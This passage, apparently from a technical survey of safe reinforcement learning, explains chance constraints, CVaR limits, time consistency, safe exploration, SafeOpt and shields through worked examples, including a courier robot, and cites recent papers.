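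Their experiments measure how much the caution worsens results. In one, the simulated vehicle had to keep its running cost low although the cheapest area was off limits. With a required safety of 60 percent, the exact method's policy had an average cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the method of Ono and colleagues. In another, a fishery manager had to maximize the catch over 100 periods with at least a 75 percent chance that the stock never fell below the level from which it could recover. With Boole's inequality, no policy appeared to meet this limit. The exact method found one that did, with a catch of 130 units. When the researchers used the inequality only for planning and checked the limit exactly, the catch was 122.

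Few designers would accept a 40 percent chance of failure where people could be hurt. The two methods become more similar as the required probability of safety approaches 100 percent, provided that perfect safety is achievable. At the strict limits typical of safety work, using the inequality is often a reasonable trade-off, except where accidents cluster or unsafe states last.

### Learning from simulated runs

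Dynamic programming over every state is impractical for a neural-network policy. Such a policy needs a gradient, meaning the direction in which a small change to its parameters most increases reward or most reduces the chance of a violation. The second of these has a convenient formula:

gradient of P(violation) = E[V × Σₜ gradient of log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

V is 1 if the run violates the limit and 0 otherwise. In effect, the training procedure runs the policy many times and makes the actions in violating runs less likely. Chow and colleagues build on this kind of estimate for limits on total cost. Their algorithms add the cost so far to the state, adjust the policy to lower the Lagrangian penalty, and raise or lower the multiplier according to the violations observed. The researchers prove that the algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve. If the set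 of permitted policies has gaps, a quite different policy may still be better.

Strict limits make violations rare, so estimates of their probability are noisy. Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021) simulate 4,096 runs per round in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If a policy is safe in 99.9 percent of runs, only about four of them contain a violation. They therefore replace the yes-or-no test of safety at each step with a smooth function, so that near misses also inform the estimate. The resulting gradient approaches the true one as the smooth function approaches the yes-or-no test. Their method requires a model of how the system moves.

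A strict probability limit also upsets the multiplier. In the basic Lagrangian method, the multiplier follows a running total of each round's shortfall in safety. With a required safety of 99.9 percent, a round at 50 percent adds 0.499. But no policy can be more than 100 percent safe, so a perfect round takes off only 0.001. One bad round therefore takes 499 perfect ones to undo, and during that time the agent is far more cautious than the limit requires. Peng and colleagues change the update, where p is the measured safety:

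- Shortfall: Δ = (1 − δ) − p
- Running total: I ← I + KΔ, but never below zero
- Multiplier: λ = aΔ + bI, but never below zero

The weights a and b are fixed. K is 0 when the shortfall is above 20 percentage points, 0.3 when it is between 5 and 20, and 1 when it is below 5. Large early failures therefore raise the multiplier only while they last.

The method was tested on a simulated car that earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car, whose speed varies at random. The car had to keep a minimum gap with a probability of 90 percent in one version and 99.9 percent in the other. Averaged over five training runs, the new method met both limits and earned more reward than any other method that met them. A small fixed penalty failed to meet the limit, a large one made safety swing rapidly, and the ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated in the 90 percent version. The test covers one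 simple task with a known model, and each limit applies to only four seconds of driving (40 steps of a tenth of a second). If these four-second periods were independent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting too close in each would give a 59 percent chance of doing so at least once in an hour.

Spacecraft engineers have begun to use similar methods. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) compute an ideal route first and then train an agent only to correct for disturbances. They do this for a simulated transfer from Earth to Mars and a simulated rocket landing. To check a chance constraint, they simulate many flights and sort them from best to worst. With 1,000 flights and an allowance of 1 percent, the 990th has to be acceptable. The check works for any uncertainty that can be simulated, but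 Chaudhary and colleagues stress that the guarantee is empirical. Its reliability depends on the simulator, the assumed disturbances and the number of flights. Training of this sort also depends on runs that violate the limit, which are harmless in simulation but may injure someone on a street.

### Bellman distributional certificates

Estimating the violation probability separately for each policy wastes data, because runs of one policy may be of little use in evaluating another. It can also lead the designer to mistake an unsafe policy for a safe one. A courier that chooses one of three routes for each of 100 trips has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ fixed plans, and some unsafe ones will look safe by luck. Lu and Yi (2026) avoid both problems in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* by computing violation probabilities from the individual steps that make up every policy.

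Their method keeps the remaining budget in the state. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the agent will overspend if it is in state s at step h with budget b left. If the policy picks action a there, then

q(s, b, h) = Σ p(s′|s, a) × q(s′, b − charge, h + 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the charge is the cost of the step. At the end, q is 1 if the agent has overspent and 0 otherwise. This is a Bellman recursion, which gives each value in terms of the values one step later. For a courier that takes the road and has no budget for injuries, q is 0.001 with one trip left. With two left it is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001999, and after ten such steps it reaches 0.00996. To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the budget down and every charge up, so the computed probability can be too high but never too low. A policy that often ends just under budget may therefore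 fail the test even though it meets the limit.

The designer rarely knows the transition probabilities, so the method takes the worst case among plausible ones. It draws n sample outcomes for every pair of state and action and records the observed frequencies p̂. A candidate distribution p counts as plausible if KL(p̂‖p) ≤ κ, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly p fits the observations. When each action has two possible outcomes,

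κ = [ln(n + 1) + ln(K/ζ)] / n

K is the number of state-action pairs, and 1 − ζ is the designer's confidence that the true probabilities are in the plausible set. At each step, the recursion uses the plausible distribution that makes overspending most likely. The result is the certificate, and if it is at most δ, the policy meets the limit unless the true probabilities lie outside the plausible set.

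Suppose the courier's operator simulates 10,000 trips on each route and sees ten road accidents and one bus-lane crash, matching the true rates. At 95 percent confidence, with one set of probabilities per route, the risk could be as high as 0.36 percent per trip by road and 0.17 percent by bus lane. Under the joint limit of 1 percent a day, the certificate therefore allows 2 road trips or 5 bus-lane trips, compared with 10 or 100 if the operator knew the true rates. Certifying 9 road trips would take about 3 million simulated trips by road. These figures leave out the safety margin that the full algorithm also holds back. The 95 percent describes confidence in the operator's estimates, while the 1 percent limits how often someone gets hurt.

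The same plausible sets serve for every step, every remaining budget and every policy. The certificate is therefore valid even for a policy that the designer picks after looking at the data, and the huge number of possible policies does not weaken it. This leads to the main theorem of Lu and Yi. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total number of samples needed is

|S||A| × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

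|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter. With this many samples, the algorithm very probably returns a policy that meets the limit and earns within ε of the best policy that meets it with a margin of ρ to spare. The first term is the price of learning about reward, and the second is the price of certifying safety. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. The best earlier bound for fixed policies grew with the square of the number of states.

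They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method that learns from such samples can do much better in every case. The proof of the safety term uses tasks in which one action in each state is slightly safer than the others. Any policy that meets the limit has to use the safer action in almost every state, so the learner has to tell apart two probabilities that differ by an amount proportional to ρ, which takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ρ². A limit on probability is harder to compute with than a limit on the average, but the number of samples needed to learn to earn reward under it grows at the same rate as in an ordinary CMDP.

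The theorem leaves the computation to a planning oracle, a solver that it assumes can find a nearly best policy among those that pass the certificate. Lu and Yi prove that finding the exact best fixed policy is NP-hard, even if the designer knows the environment perfectly and nothing in it is random. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Each item becomes a step at which the agent can take it or leave it, its value becomes reward, its weight becomes cost, and the bag's capacity becomes the budget. The theorem also requires that each action has only a few possible outcomes and that the designer can sample from any state, which usually means having a simulator.

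In a small enough problem, the solver can find the best policy. Lu and Yi simulated a battery on a standard 14-node model of a power grid, allowing at most a 15 percent chance that line overloads would exceed a budget. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, the algorithm picked the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. Limiting average overload to 15 percent of the budget guarantees the same probability limit, by Markov's inequality. With the same kind of safety margin for estimation error, however, that method returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples per pair. With perfect knowledge of the grid, its best policy earned only 0.2 percent less than the best policy under the chance constraint. The practical advantage of the chance constraint on this task was mostly that it needed less data.

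Lu and Yi offer a gradient method for policies that choose actions at random and for environments too complicated to model. Training can end at a policy that is neither the best nor safe, so the algorithm then tests the finished policy in new runs and counts how many go over budget. With a limit of 1 percent, a margin of half a percentage point and 95 percent confidence, the test takes about 295,000 runs. The policy passes only if at most 0.75 percent of those runs go over budget. Otherwise, the algorithm reports the case as unresolved.

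## Limits on the severity of the worst cases

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run goes over budget, regardless of how far over it goes. A designer who cares about severity can instead limit the average harm in the worst cases. Severity also matters in law, where it helps determine whether a risk is substantial.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The two standard measures of bad outcomes come from finance. As before, C is the total cost of a trajectory. Value-at-risk (VaR) at the 99 percent level is the smallest amount that C stays within on at least 99 percent of runs. For any level α,

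VaR(C) = min { z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ α }

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average cost of the worst 1 − α of runs, here the worst 1 percent. These runs form the tail of the cost distribution, and VaR is the cost at which the tail begins. Chow and colleagues call α a confidence level, but it only sets the size of the tail and does not measure how sure the designer is of the estimates.

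For the courier, the measures come out as follows, with footpath trips making up the rest of each day.

| Day's deliveries | Expected injuries | VaR, 99% level | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by road | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 2 by bus lane | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 by road | 0.1 | 1 | 1.48 | 2.15 |
| 100 by bus lane | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 52.5 |

A courier that uses the bus lane all day crashes on 0.995 percent of days. That is just under 1 percent, so its VaR is 0, and by this measure the bus lane is safer than the road. CVaR reverses the ranking, at 50 injuries for the bus lane and 1.48 for the road.

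### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Working out CVaR from its definition takes two stages, since the designer has to find where the tail begins before averaging over it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, combined the two in one formula:

CVaR(C) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[(C − ν)₊] / (1 − α)

Here ν is a trial threshold, and (C − ν)₊ is the amount by which a run's cost exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't.

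Suppose exactly 1 percent of runs have a cost C above ν. Then E[(C − ν)₊] is the average across all runs of the excess above ν, with the other 99 percent counted as zero. Dividing by 0.01 gives the average excess among the worst 1 percent, and adding ν gives their average cost, which is the CVaR.

The total is lowest when the threshold ν is the VaR. Raising ν by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(C > ν)/(1 − α) times as much. Raising ν therefore lowers the total while more than 1 percent of runs have a cost above ν, and increases it once fewer than 1 percent do. Minimizing the total gives the designer the VaR as well as the CVaR. For 100 road trips, the formula gives 10 at ν = 0, 1.48 at ν = 1 and 2.02 at ν = 2, so the VaR is 1 and the CVaR is 1.48.

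The original proof assumes that costs vary continuously, but injuries come in whole numbers. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) also covers that case. With 100 road trips a day, two or more people are injured on only 0.46 percent of days, so the worst 1 percent consists of those days plus enough one-injury days to make up the remaining 0.54 percent.

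In investment problems with a finite set of scenarios, the formula can turn the task into a linear program. This doesn't work for a neural-network policy, but the formula still helps because it contains only an average, which a designer can estimate from sample runs.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, called a measure of risk coherent if it has four properties. Stated in terms of cost, they are:

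- Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk.
- Multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- If one policy costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its risk is at least as high.
- The risk of two activities together is no more than the sum of their separate risks. This is subadditivity.

CVaR has all four properties, but VaR lacks subadditivity. Suppose an operator has two courier robots, each making 10 road trips a day. Each robot has a 0.996 percent chance of an accident per day, so each has a VaR of 0. Together they have a 1.98 percent chance, and their joint VaR is 1, which exceeds the sum of their separate VaRs. Their CVaRs are 1 each and 1.02 together, well below the sum of 2. If a regulator required a VaR of 0 from each robot separately, a fleet of 100 such robots could comply and still injure someone on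 63 percent of days.

*Subadditivity re–examined* finds that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. That finding concerns financial assets, whose values change constantly. The courier's cost is zero on nearly every day and jumps on a few, and it is easy to construct examples with such costs in which VaR is not subadditive.

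### How a CVaR limit compares with the earlier limits

A CVaR limit implies a chance constraint. The average cost inside the tail can't be lower than the cost at which the tail begins, so VaR never exceeds CVaR. If the 99 percent CVaR is at most d, the VaR is at most d too, so the probability that C exceeds d is at most 1 percent.

A policy can satisfy a chance constraint even when its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm in the worst cases, exceeds the budget. With a budget of ten injuries and a risk allowance of 1 percent, a chance constraint permits 100 bus-lane trips in which a crash would injure 50 people, although their CVaR is 50, five times the budget. If a crash injured 500 people, the constraint would still permit the trips, but their CVaR would rise to 500.

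A CVaR limit compares less favourably with a limit on expected harm. Setting ν to 0 in the formula gives E[C]/(1 − α), and CVaR can't be higher than that because it is the minimum over all thresholds. If the probability of harm is below 1 − α, the minimum is at ν = 0 and the two are equal. At the 99 percent level, CVaR is then 100 times the expected cost, which is why 10 road trips and 2 bus-lane trips have the same CVaR in the table. Among policies with harm this rare, limiting CVaR to 1 injury rules out the same ones as limiting expected injuries to 0.01.

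When the probability of harm exceeds the tail probability, the CVaR limit is looser than the limit on expected injuries. A CVaR limit of 1.5 injuries allows 100 road trips, while the corresponding limit of 0.015 expected injuries allows 15. Either limit would instead allow 3 bus-lane trips.

A designer can make CVaR more sensitive to rare disasters by choosing a smaller tail. Over the worst 0.1 percent of days, CVaR is 10 for the 2 bus-lane trips and only 1.04 for the 10 road trips. The tail would have to shrink to about 1 day in 5,000 for the CVaR of the 2 bus-lane trips to reach the full 50.

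### Training an agent under a CVaR limit

To train a policy under such a limit, Chow and colleagues put the formula into the Lagrangian method. The agent maximises

E[R] − λ × ( ν + E[(C − ν)₊] / (1 − α) − d )

over both the policy and the threshold ν. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy many times and record the total cost of each run.
2. Update ν. If more than 1 − α of the runs reach it, raise it. If fewer do, lower it.
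3. Update the policy. Make the actions in runs that exceed ν less likely, in proportion to the excess, and balance this against reward.
4. Update λ as in the basic Lagrangian method, using the current ν to estimate the CVaR.

Here a run that exceeds the threshold by 50 has fifty times the weight of one that exceeds it by 1, whereas the corresponding method for chance constraints gives every violating run the same weight.

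The threshold changes fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier, so each of the first two has nearly settled before the next one changes much. Chow and colleagues' convergence proof relies on this ordering.

They also give versions that learn after every step instead of after each whole run. As with a chance constraint on total cost, the designer adds the remaining budget to the state, but here the budget starts at ν. The agent loses λ/(1 − α) points for every unit the budget is below zero at the end of the run.

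### Early experiments

Chow and colleagues first tested these algorithms on the problem of when to buy some goods. The price starts at 1. At each step it doubles with a probability of 65 percent and otherwise halves, and waiting costs 0.1. The worst 5 percent of runs had to cost no more than 3 on average. They used 500,000 sample runs and tested each finished policy on 10,000 more.

| How the agent learned | Limit | Average cost | CVaR, worst 5% |
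|---|---|---|---|
| From whole runs | none | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| From whole runs | CVaR | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Mostly step by step | none | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Mostly step by step | CVaR | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Mostly step by step | chance constraint | 1.82 | 4.01 |

Both CVaR-limited agents in the table met the limit by a wide margin, but the one that learned from whole runs did so at an average cost 70 percent higher than without a limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this margin to local optima, and suggest blending the cautious policy with the unconstrained one until the limit is only just met. The last row is a practical example of a policy that satisfies a chance constraint but not the CVaR limit. Its 95 percent VaR was 2.3, within the limit of 3, but the average cost of its worst 5 percent of runs was 4.01.

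The other test used an Adobe simulator built from real data to model visitors to a large company's website. The agent chose among four classes of advertisement over 15 steps and earned a point per click. The constraint was that the worst 5 percent of visitors average at least 0.12 clicks. With a million sample runs, the whole-run method raised the average for this group from 0.037 clicks to 0.126, while the average over all visitors fell from 0.396 to 0.287.

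### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work uses neural networks and the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, usually with a limit of 25 on the average cost. *BCPPO* (2026), for example, reports that 18 of 175 agents trained across five tasks met the average limit but had a CVaR above it. The paper's CVaR-based method matched or beat the competing methods on both reward and CVaR in 13 of 30 comparisons. In the other 17, one method earned more reward and the other had the lower CVaR.

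Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, found much higher costs in the worst cases. They tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, and the average cost of the worst 10 percent of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Much of this excess came from agents whose overall average cost also exceeded the limit. Only CPO met the limit of 25 on average, with a mean cost of 19 on one task. Its worst 10 percent of runs still averaged 139, and it earned about a ninth of the reward of the best agents.

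The next target was an average of 25 across the worst 10 percent of cases. On the same task, four families of stricter or tail-aware constraints cut the reward to almost nothing, yet the tail average stayed above about 130. OQ-SAC, a method designed to meet such limits, met the tail limit in every training run on three of four locomotion tasks, in which a robot must limit its speed, but failed on all four navigation tasks. A variant that penalised only average cost also met the tail limit on both locomotion tasks where it was tested, so penalising the tail average (CVaR) was not essential there.

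Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can limit the severity of its worst cases only if it can often be safe and earn a high reward in the same run. In one button-pressing task, some safe runs earned a high reward, but only 7 percent of runs were safe. They describe the link between such runs and control of the worst cases as an association, because every task in which the worst cases could be controlled was a locomotion task.

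Navigation is not always so difficult. In their utility-constrained policies (UCP), Moghimi and Ávila Pires use the formula's second term as the penalty, with ν fixed at the budget. They tested a car robot on a series of goals, a task Tetteh and Fleming did not use. The figures in the earlier table imply that the main UCP agent's CVaR for the worst 10 percent of runs was between 29.5 and 31. For the version trained for a single limit, it was at most about 25.6. The main agent earned 33.3 points, only slightly less than the 34.0 earned by an otherwise identical agent with a limit on the average, and it went over the budget in 9 percent of runs instead of 36 percent.

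Researchers have begun to use CVaR when fine-tuning language models as well, which a later section covers.

### Estimating the tail from few runs

Tetteh and Fleming test each trained agent 100 times and average the ten runs with the highest cost to get their tail figures. If they used the worst 1 percent instead, they would have only one run per agent.

Estimating CVaR from a sample can be badly misleading when harm is rare. If the courier's operator simulates 100 days of using only the bus lane, there is a 37 percent chance that no crash occurs, and the estimated CVaR is then 0 instead of the true 50. A thousand simulated days would contain ten crashes on average, but seven would not be unusual, and the worst ten days would then average 35 injuries instead of 50. With 13 crashes, the worst ten days would still average 50, so nearly all the errors are underestimates.

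Training also has few samples to draw on, since only runs beyond the threshold contribute to the penalty. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) limits the CVaR of a robot's speed at individual steps, so a single run supplies many samples. Even then, the penalty applies at few steps, which makes the task harder to learn.

One remedy is importance sampling, which Chow and colleagues left for future work. The designer simulates bad events more often than they really occur and gives each a correspondingly smaller weight. To do this, the designer must know in advance which events are bad and how much more often they occur in the simulator than in reality.

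Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a bound instead. They show that the usual estimates, whether from counting violations or from CVaR, break down when the permitted violations are very rare. Cantelli's inequality needs only the mean μ and the variance σ² of the cost, which every run helps to estimate:

P(C ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

The method stayed safe more reliably than its competitors in all three test environments, but it is cautious. To guarantee at most a 1 percent probability of exceeding the limit, it needs the average cost to be nearly ten standard deviations below that limit, although 2.3 would be enough if costs followed a bell curve. The inequality also doesn't help with a disaster that never appears in the data. After 100 simulated days without a crash, the courier's estimated mean and variance are both zero, so the bound is zero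 too.

### Plans that stop looking optimal

A policy is time-consistent if, after every possible history, the rest of the policy is still optimal. That is the definition in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026), and a policy chosen for its CVaR may not satisfy it. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example in which the agent wants the best possible average over its worst 10 percent of outcomes. Nine times in ten it receives 2 points straight away. Otherwise it reaches a second state, where it has two options:

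- take 0 points for certain
- gamble, with a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 point and a 10 percent chance of losing 2

At the start, the worst 10 percent of outcomes are the ones that pass through the second state. Gambling there averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points, more than the 0 from not gambling, so the optimal plan is to gamble. But if the agent reaches that state and recalculates, the worst 10 percent of the gamble is a loss of 2, so taking 0 looks better. The agent then abandons its original plan, even though that plan already accounted for reaching this state.

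*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes how a decision-maker who will consider Y riskier than Z tomorrow, whatever happens in the meantime, can still consider Z riskier today. This inconsistency also rules out ordinary dynamic programming, which requires the best plan for the later stages to remain best. Switching to another measure is unlikely to help, because most coherent measures seem to have the same defect, according to *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015).

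The agent can commit to its original plan. Gagne and Dayan do this by changing, over time, the size of the tail, which is the share of worst outcomes the agent averages over. In their example, it grows from 10 percent at the start to 100 percent in the second state, where the agent takes the option with the best average. In the step-by-step method of Chow and colleagues, the remaining budget similarly ties later choices to a threshold set at the start. Such an agent needs memory, and it will take gambles that its 10 percent standard would reject if applied afresh. Under the Model Penal Code, an earlier cautious plan would not settle whether a later gamble was reckless.

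The alternative is nested CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step. With c₀, c₁ and so on as the costs of successive steps, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) gives a formula that, without discounting, reads:

nested CVaR = CVaR[ c₀ + CVaR[ c₁ + CVaR[ c₂ + … ] ] ]

When conditional value at risk (CVaR) is applied at each step, its value depends on the state the agent has reached by then. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that risk measures applied step by step are time-consistent and that the best policy then depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no extra memory.

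The drawback of nested CVaR is that its caution compounds with each step. Taking the worst 10 percent of the worst 10 percent shifts the weight to the worst 1 percent, and each further step shrinks the tail again. In a longer version of Gagne and Dayan's example, the agent accepts a certain loss of 4 points to avoid a tiny chance of losing 5. For the courier at the 99 percent level, each road trip adds 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 injuries to the nested CVaR. A day of 100 road trips therefore has a nested CVaR of 10, compared with an ordinary CVaR of 1.48, and a limit of 1.5 allows 15 road trips instead of 100. The limit of 0.015 expected injuries allows the same number, because the chance of an accident on any single trip is smaller than the 1 percent tail.

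A designer can also start from the policy and look for a risk measure that fits it. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* takes a policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs step-by-step risk measures under which that policy is time-consistent. Time consistency is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe, since the designer can obtain it by changing the measure without changing the agent's behaviour.

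## Keeping violations rare while the agent is still learning

The limits in the last three sections usually apply to the finished policy, not to the trial runs that produce it. In the Lagrangian example, the courier took the road all day in one of every ten rounds, and the expected harm in those rounds was ten times the limit. To certify a policy, the operator also simulated 10,000 trips on each of the three routes, which would have injured about 60 people on real streets.

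*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) are safe only once they converge, and may break their constraints before then. Safe exploration means learning about an unknown environment while keeping violations rare or absent. It is difficult because the agent has to judge an action's risk before it has much experience of that action.

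### What "99 percent safe" can mean

A guarantee for a learning agent can contain two different probabilities. One is the chance of harm in the world. The other is the confidence level, which is how sure the designer is that the estimate of that chance is right. The courier's operator might call either of the following "99 percent safe":

- **Ten road trips a day.** The operator knows the accident rate exactly, and 99 days in 100 pass without an accident. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one accident is 63 percent, and more data would not lower it.
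- **A footbridge.** The bridge either carries the robot every time or collapses at the first crossing. Inspections leave the operator 99 percent sure that it is strong enough. Over 100 days, the chance of a collapse is still 1 percent, and one more inspection might settle the matter.

Many guarantees need both a limit on risk and a level of confidence that the risk is within that limit. If the courier goes 459 days without an accident under an unchanged policy, the operator can be 99 percent confident that the daily risk is at most 1 percent. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) likewise bounds a policy's violation probability at a chosen confidence. The bound assumes that the sampled runs are representative of runs after deployment. The paper calls this assumption trivial, although its introduction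 lists differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety.

The distinction also matters for recklessness, because the operator's estimate of a risk can differ from the actual risk. A later section covers which of the two the legal test uses.

### Staying where return is possible

Many exploration methods assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. A crashed helicopter can't. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore require the agent to stay where it can probably still get home. An exploration policy is safe at level p if there is some return policy for which

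average over β of P(the agent gets home) ≥ p

Here β is the designer's belief, which assigns a probability to each environment that might be the real one. The agent follows the exploration policy until someone recalls it at a random time, then switches to the return policy.

Moldovan and Abbeel reject three simpler definitions:

- **A list of safe states and actions.** The same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does next and how often it visits a state.
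- **A way home in every possible environment.** This is not enough if the way home is different in each and the agent can't tell which environment it is in.
- **A way home in the average environment.** Suppose a gate on the courier's way back is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. Averaging the two gives a gate that opens on half of all attempts, so a patient robot would always get through. In reality, it has a 50 percent chance of being stuck for good.

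Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They use the average environment, but at each step they subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about where the step leads. Their algorithm first finds the return policy with the best penalised chance of getting home from each state. It then solves a CMDP that rewards exploration while keeping this chance at or above p.

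They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. The table shows how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as a fall in entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
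| 70% | 35,975 |

Without a limit, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest of these limits more than doubled how much it learned. A 98 percent limit that was based on the average environment and left out the penalty did as badly as no limit.

The level p combines the chance of harm with the agent's uncertainty about its environment. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's smaller examples, a move is safe at level 0.8 because an unseen square has five equally likely heights, one of which would block the way back. The movement itself isn't random, so the 0.8 reflects only the agent's uncertainty about the height. A move with a known 20 percent chance of the robot slipping into a pit would also be safe at level 0.8.

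The ability to return is also a poor measure of harm to other people, since a courier that injures a pedestrian can still drive home. The same framework can instead limit the probability that the agent leaves a set of states the designer has marked as safe.

### Growing a set of certified actions

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a few settings that are known to be safe and works outwards. The original uses one score for both performance and safety, while later versions allow separate ones. Suppose the courier's operator wants to find the best speed at which the robot always keeps at least 50 cm from pedestrians:

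1. Start at a speed known to be safe, such as 10 km/h, and measure the clearance.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ for every speed, including untested ones.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the clearance at each speed, μ − βσ.
4. Extend the safe set using the Lipschitz constant L, the most that clearance can change per km/h. If the lower bound at 10 km/h is 80 cm and L is 5 cm, clearance at 16 km/h is at least 80 − 6 × 5 = 50 cm. Every speed from 10 to 16 km/h is therefore safe.
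5. Consider the safe speeds that might be the best or might help to extend the set. Test the one with the widest bounds, and go back to step 2.

The guarantee depends on β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the most common formula:

β = B + R√(2(I + 1 + ln(1/ζ)))

B is an upper bound on the complexity of the unknown function, R describes the measurement noise, I is the most information about the function that could have been gained from the measurements so far, and 1 − ζ is the confidence level. Because the function is fixed and only the data are random, a 99 percent confidence level means that if the operator repeated the whole procedure many times, the bounds would hold throughout in at least 99 percent of cases.

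Requiring more confidence widens the bounds only slightly, because ζ appears only inside a logarithm. The logarithm doesn't reduce the effect of B, which is very hard to derive from practical knowledge. The formula also tends to give bounds so wide that the agent can't explore. All the implementations Fiedler and colleagues knew of therefore used a rule of thumb, such as setting β to 2, which voids the guarantee.

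Fiedler and colleagues tested that rule on 100 random functions, with 10,000 sets of measurements for each. On average, the bounds failed for 27 percent of the sets. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, and 2,862 of those runs tried at least one unsafe setting. They propose three algorithms. One calculates a valid β but still needs B, while the other two rely on L instead of B for their safety guarantees. The agent can't safely estimate L for itself, because the measurements it would need must already be safe.

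*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops the Lipschitz constant from SafeOpt, so safety depends only on the Gaussian process bounds. StageOpt, one of several successors listed in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), finishes expanding the safe set before searching for the best setting. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that SafeOpt expands in every direction, including those already known to be worse, and proposes a method that expands only where the best setting might lie.

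SafeOpt can test any setting in its safe set immediately, but a robot has to travel to a state before it can measure anything there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore also requires that the agent be able to reach a new state from the safe set and then get back through safe states.

The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same time to update however much data there is. Its error bound is the sum of a noise term, which shrinks as measurements accumulate, and L times the radius of the neighbourhood, which stays fixed. With the values in the paper's 400-cell test, the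 bound is about 0.14 after 10 measurements near a cell and 0.10 after 100, and it can't fall below 0.08.

On a Martian terrain map where a sixth of the cells were too steep, Murali and colleagues' new method explored in 0.79 seconds without a violation, while a Gaussian process method took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The difference in violations means little because it comes from a single map. They also report that their method certified 1,979 cells, nearly three times as many as the Gaussian process method, but the map is a 40 by 40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells.

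Their agent never enters an unsafe state, at the chosen confidence level. The guarantee assumes that the agent starts in safe states, knows L and the size of the noise, and knows exactly where each action leads. Because movement is deterministic, the confidence level is the only probability in the guarantee.

### Shields

A shield is a filter between the agent and the environment that blocks dangerous actions. The designer can build one by working backwards from harm:

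1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every state in which all the available actions might lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are no new states to mark.
4. Block every action that might lead from an unmarked state to a marked one.

If a narrow ramp ends in a drop and leaves the courier no room to turn round, the shield stops the courier from entering it, even though the first metre is harmless. The agent can explore the remaining actions freely.

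As Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, the designer needs a model of the whole environment to do this, and often there isn't one. A strict shield would also block the road and the bus lane completely, because any trip on either might injure someone.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, train the filter instead of building it from a model. It corrects each proposed action u in state x until

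A(x, u) ≤ F(α − V(x))

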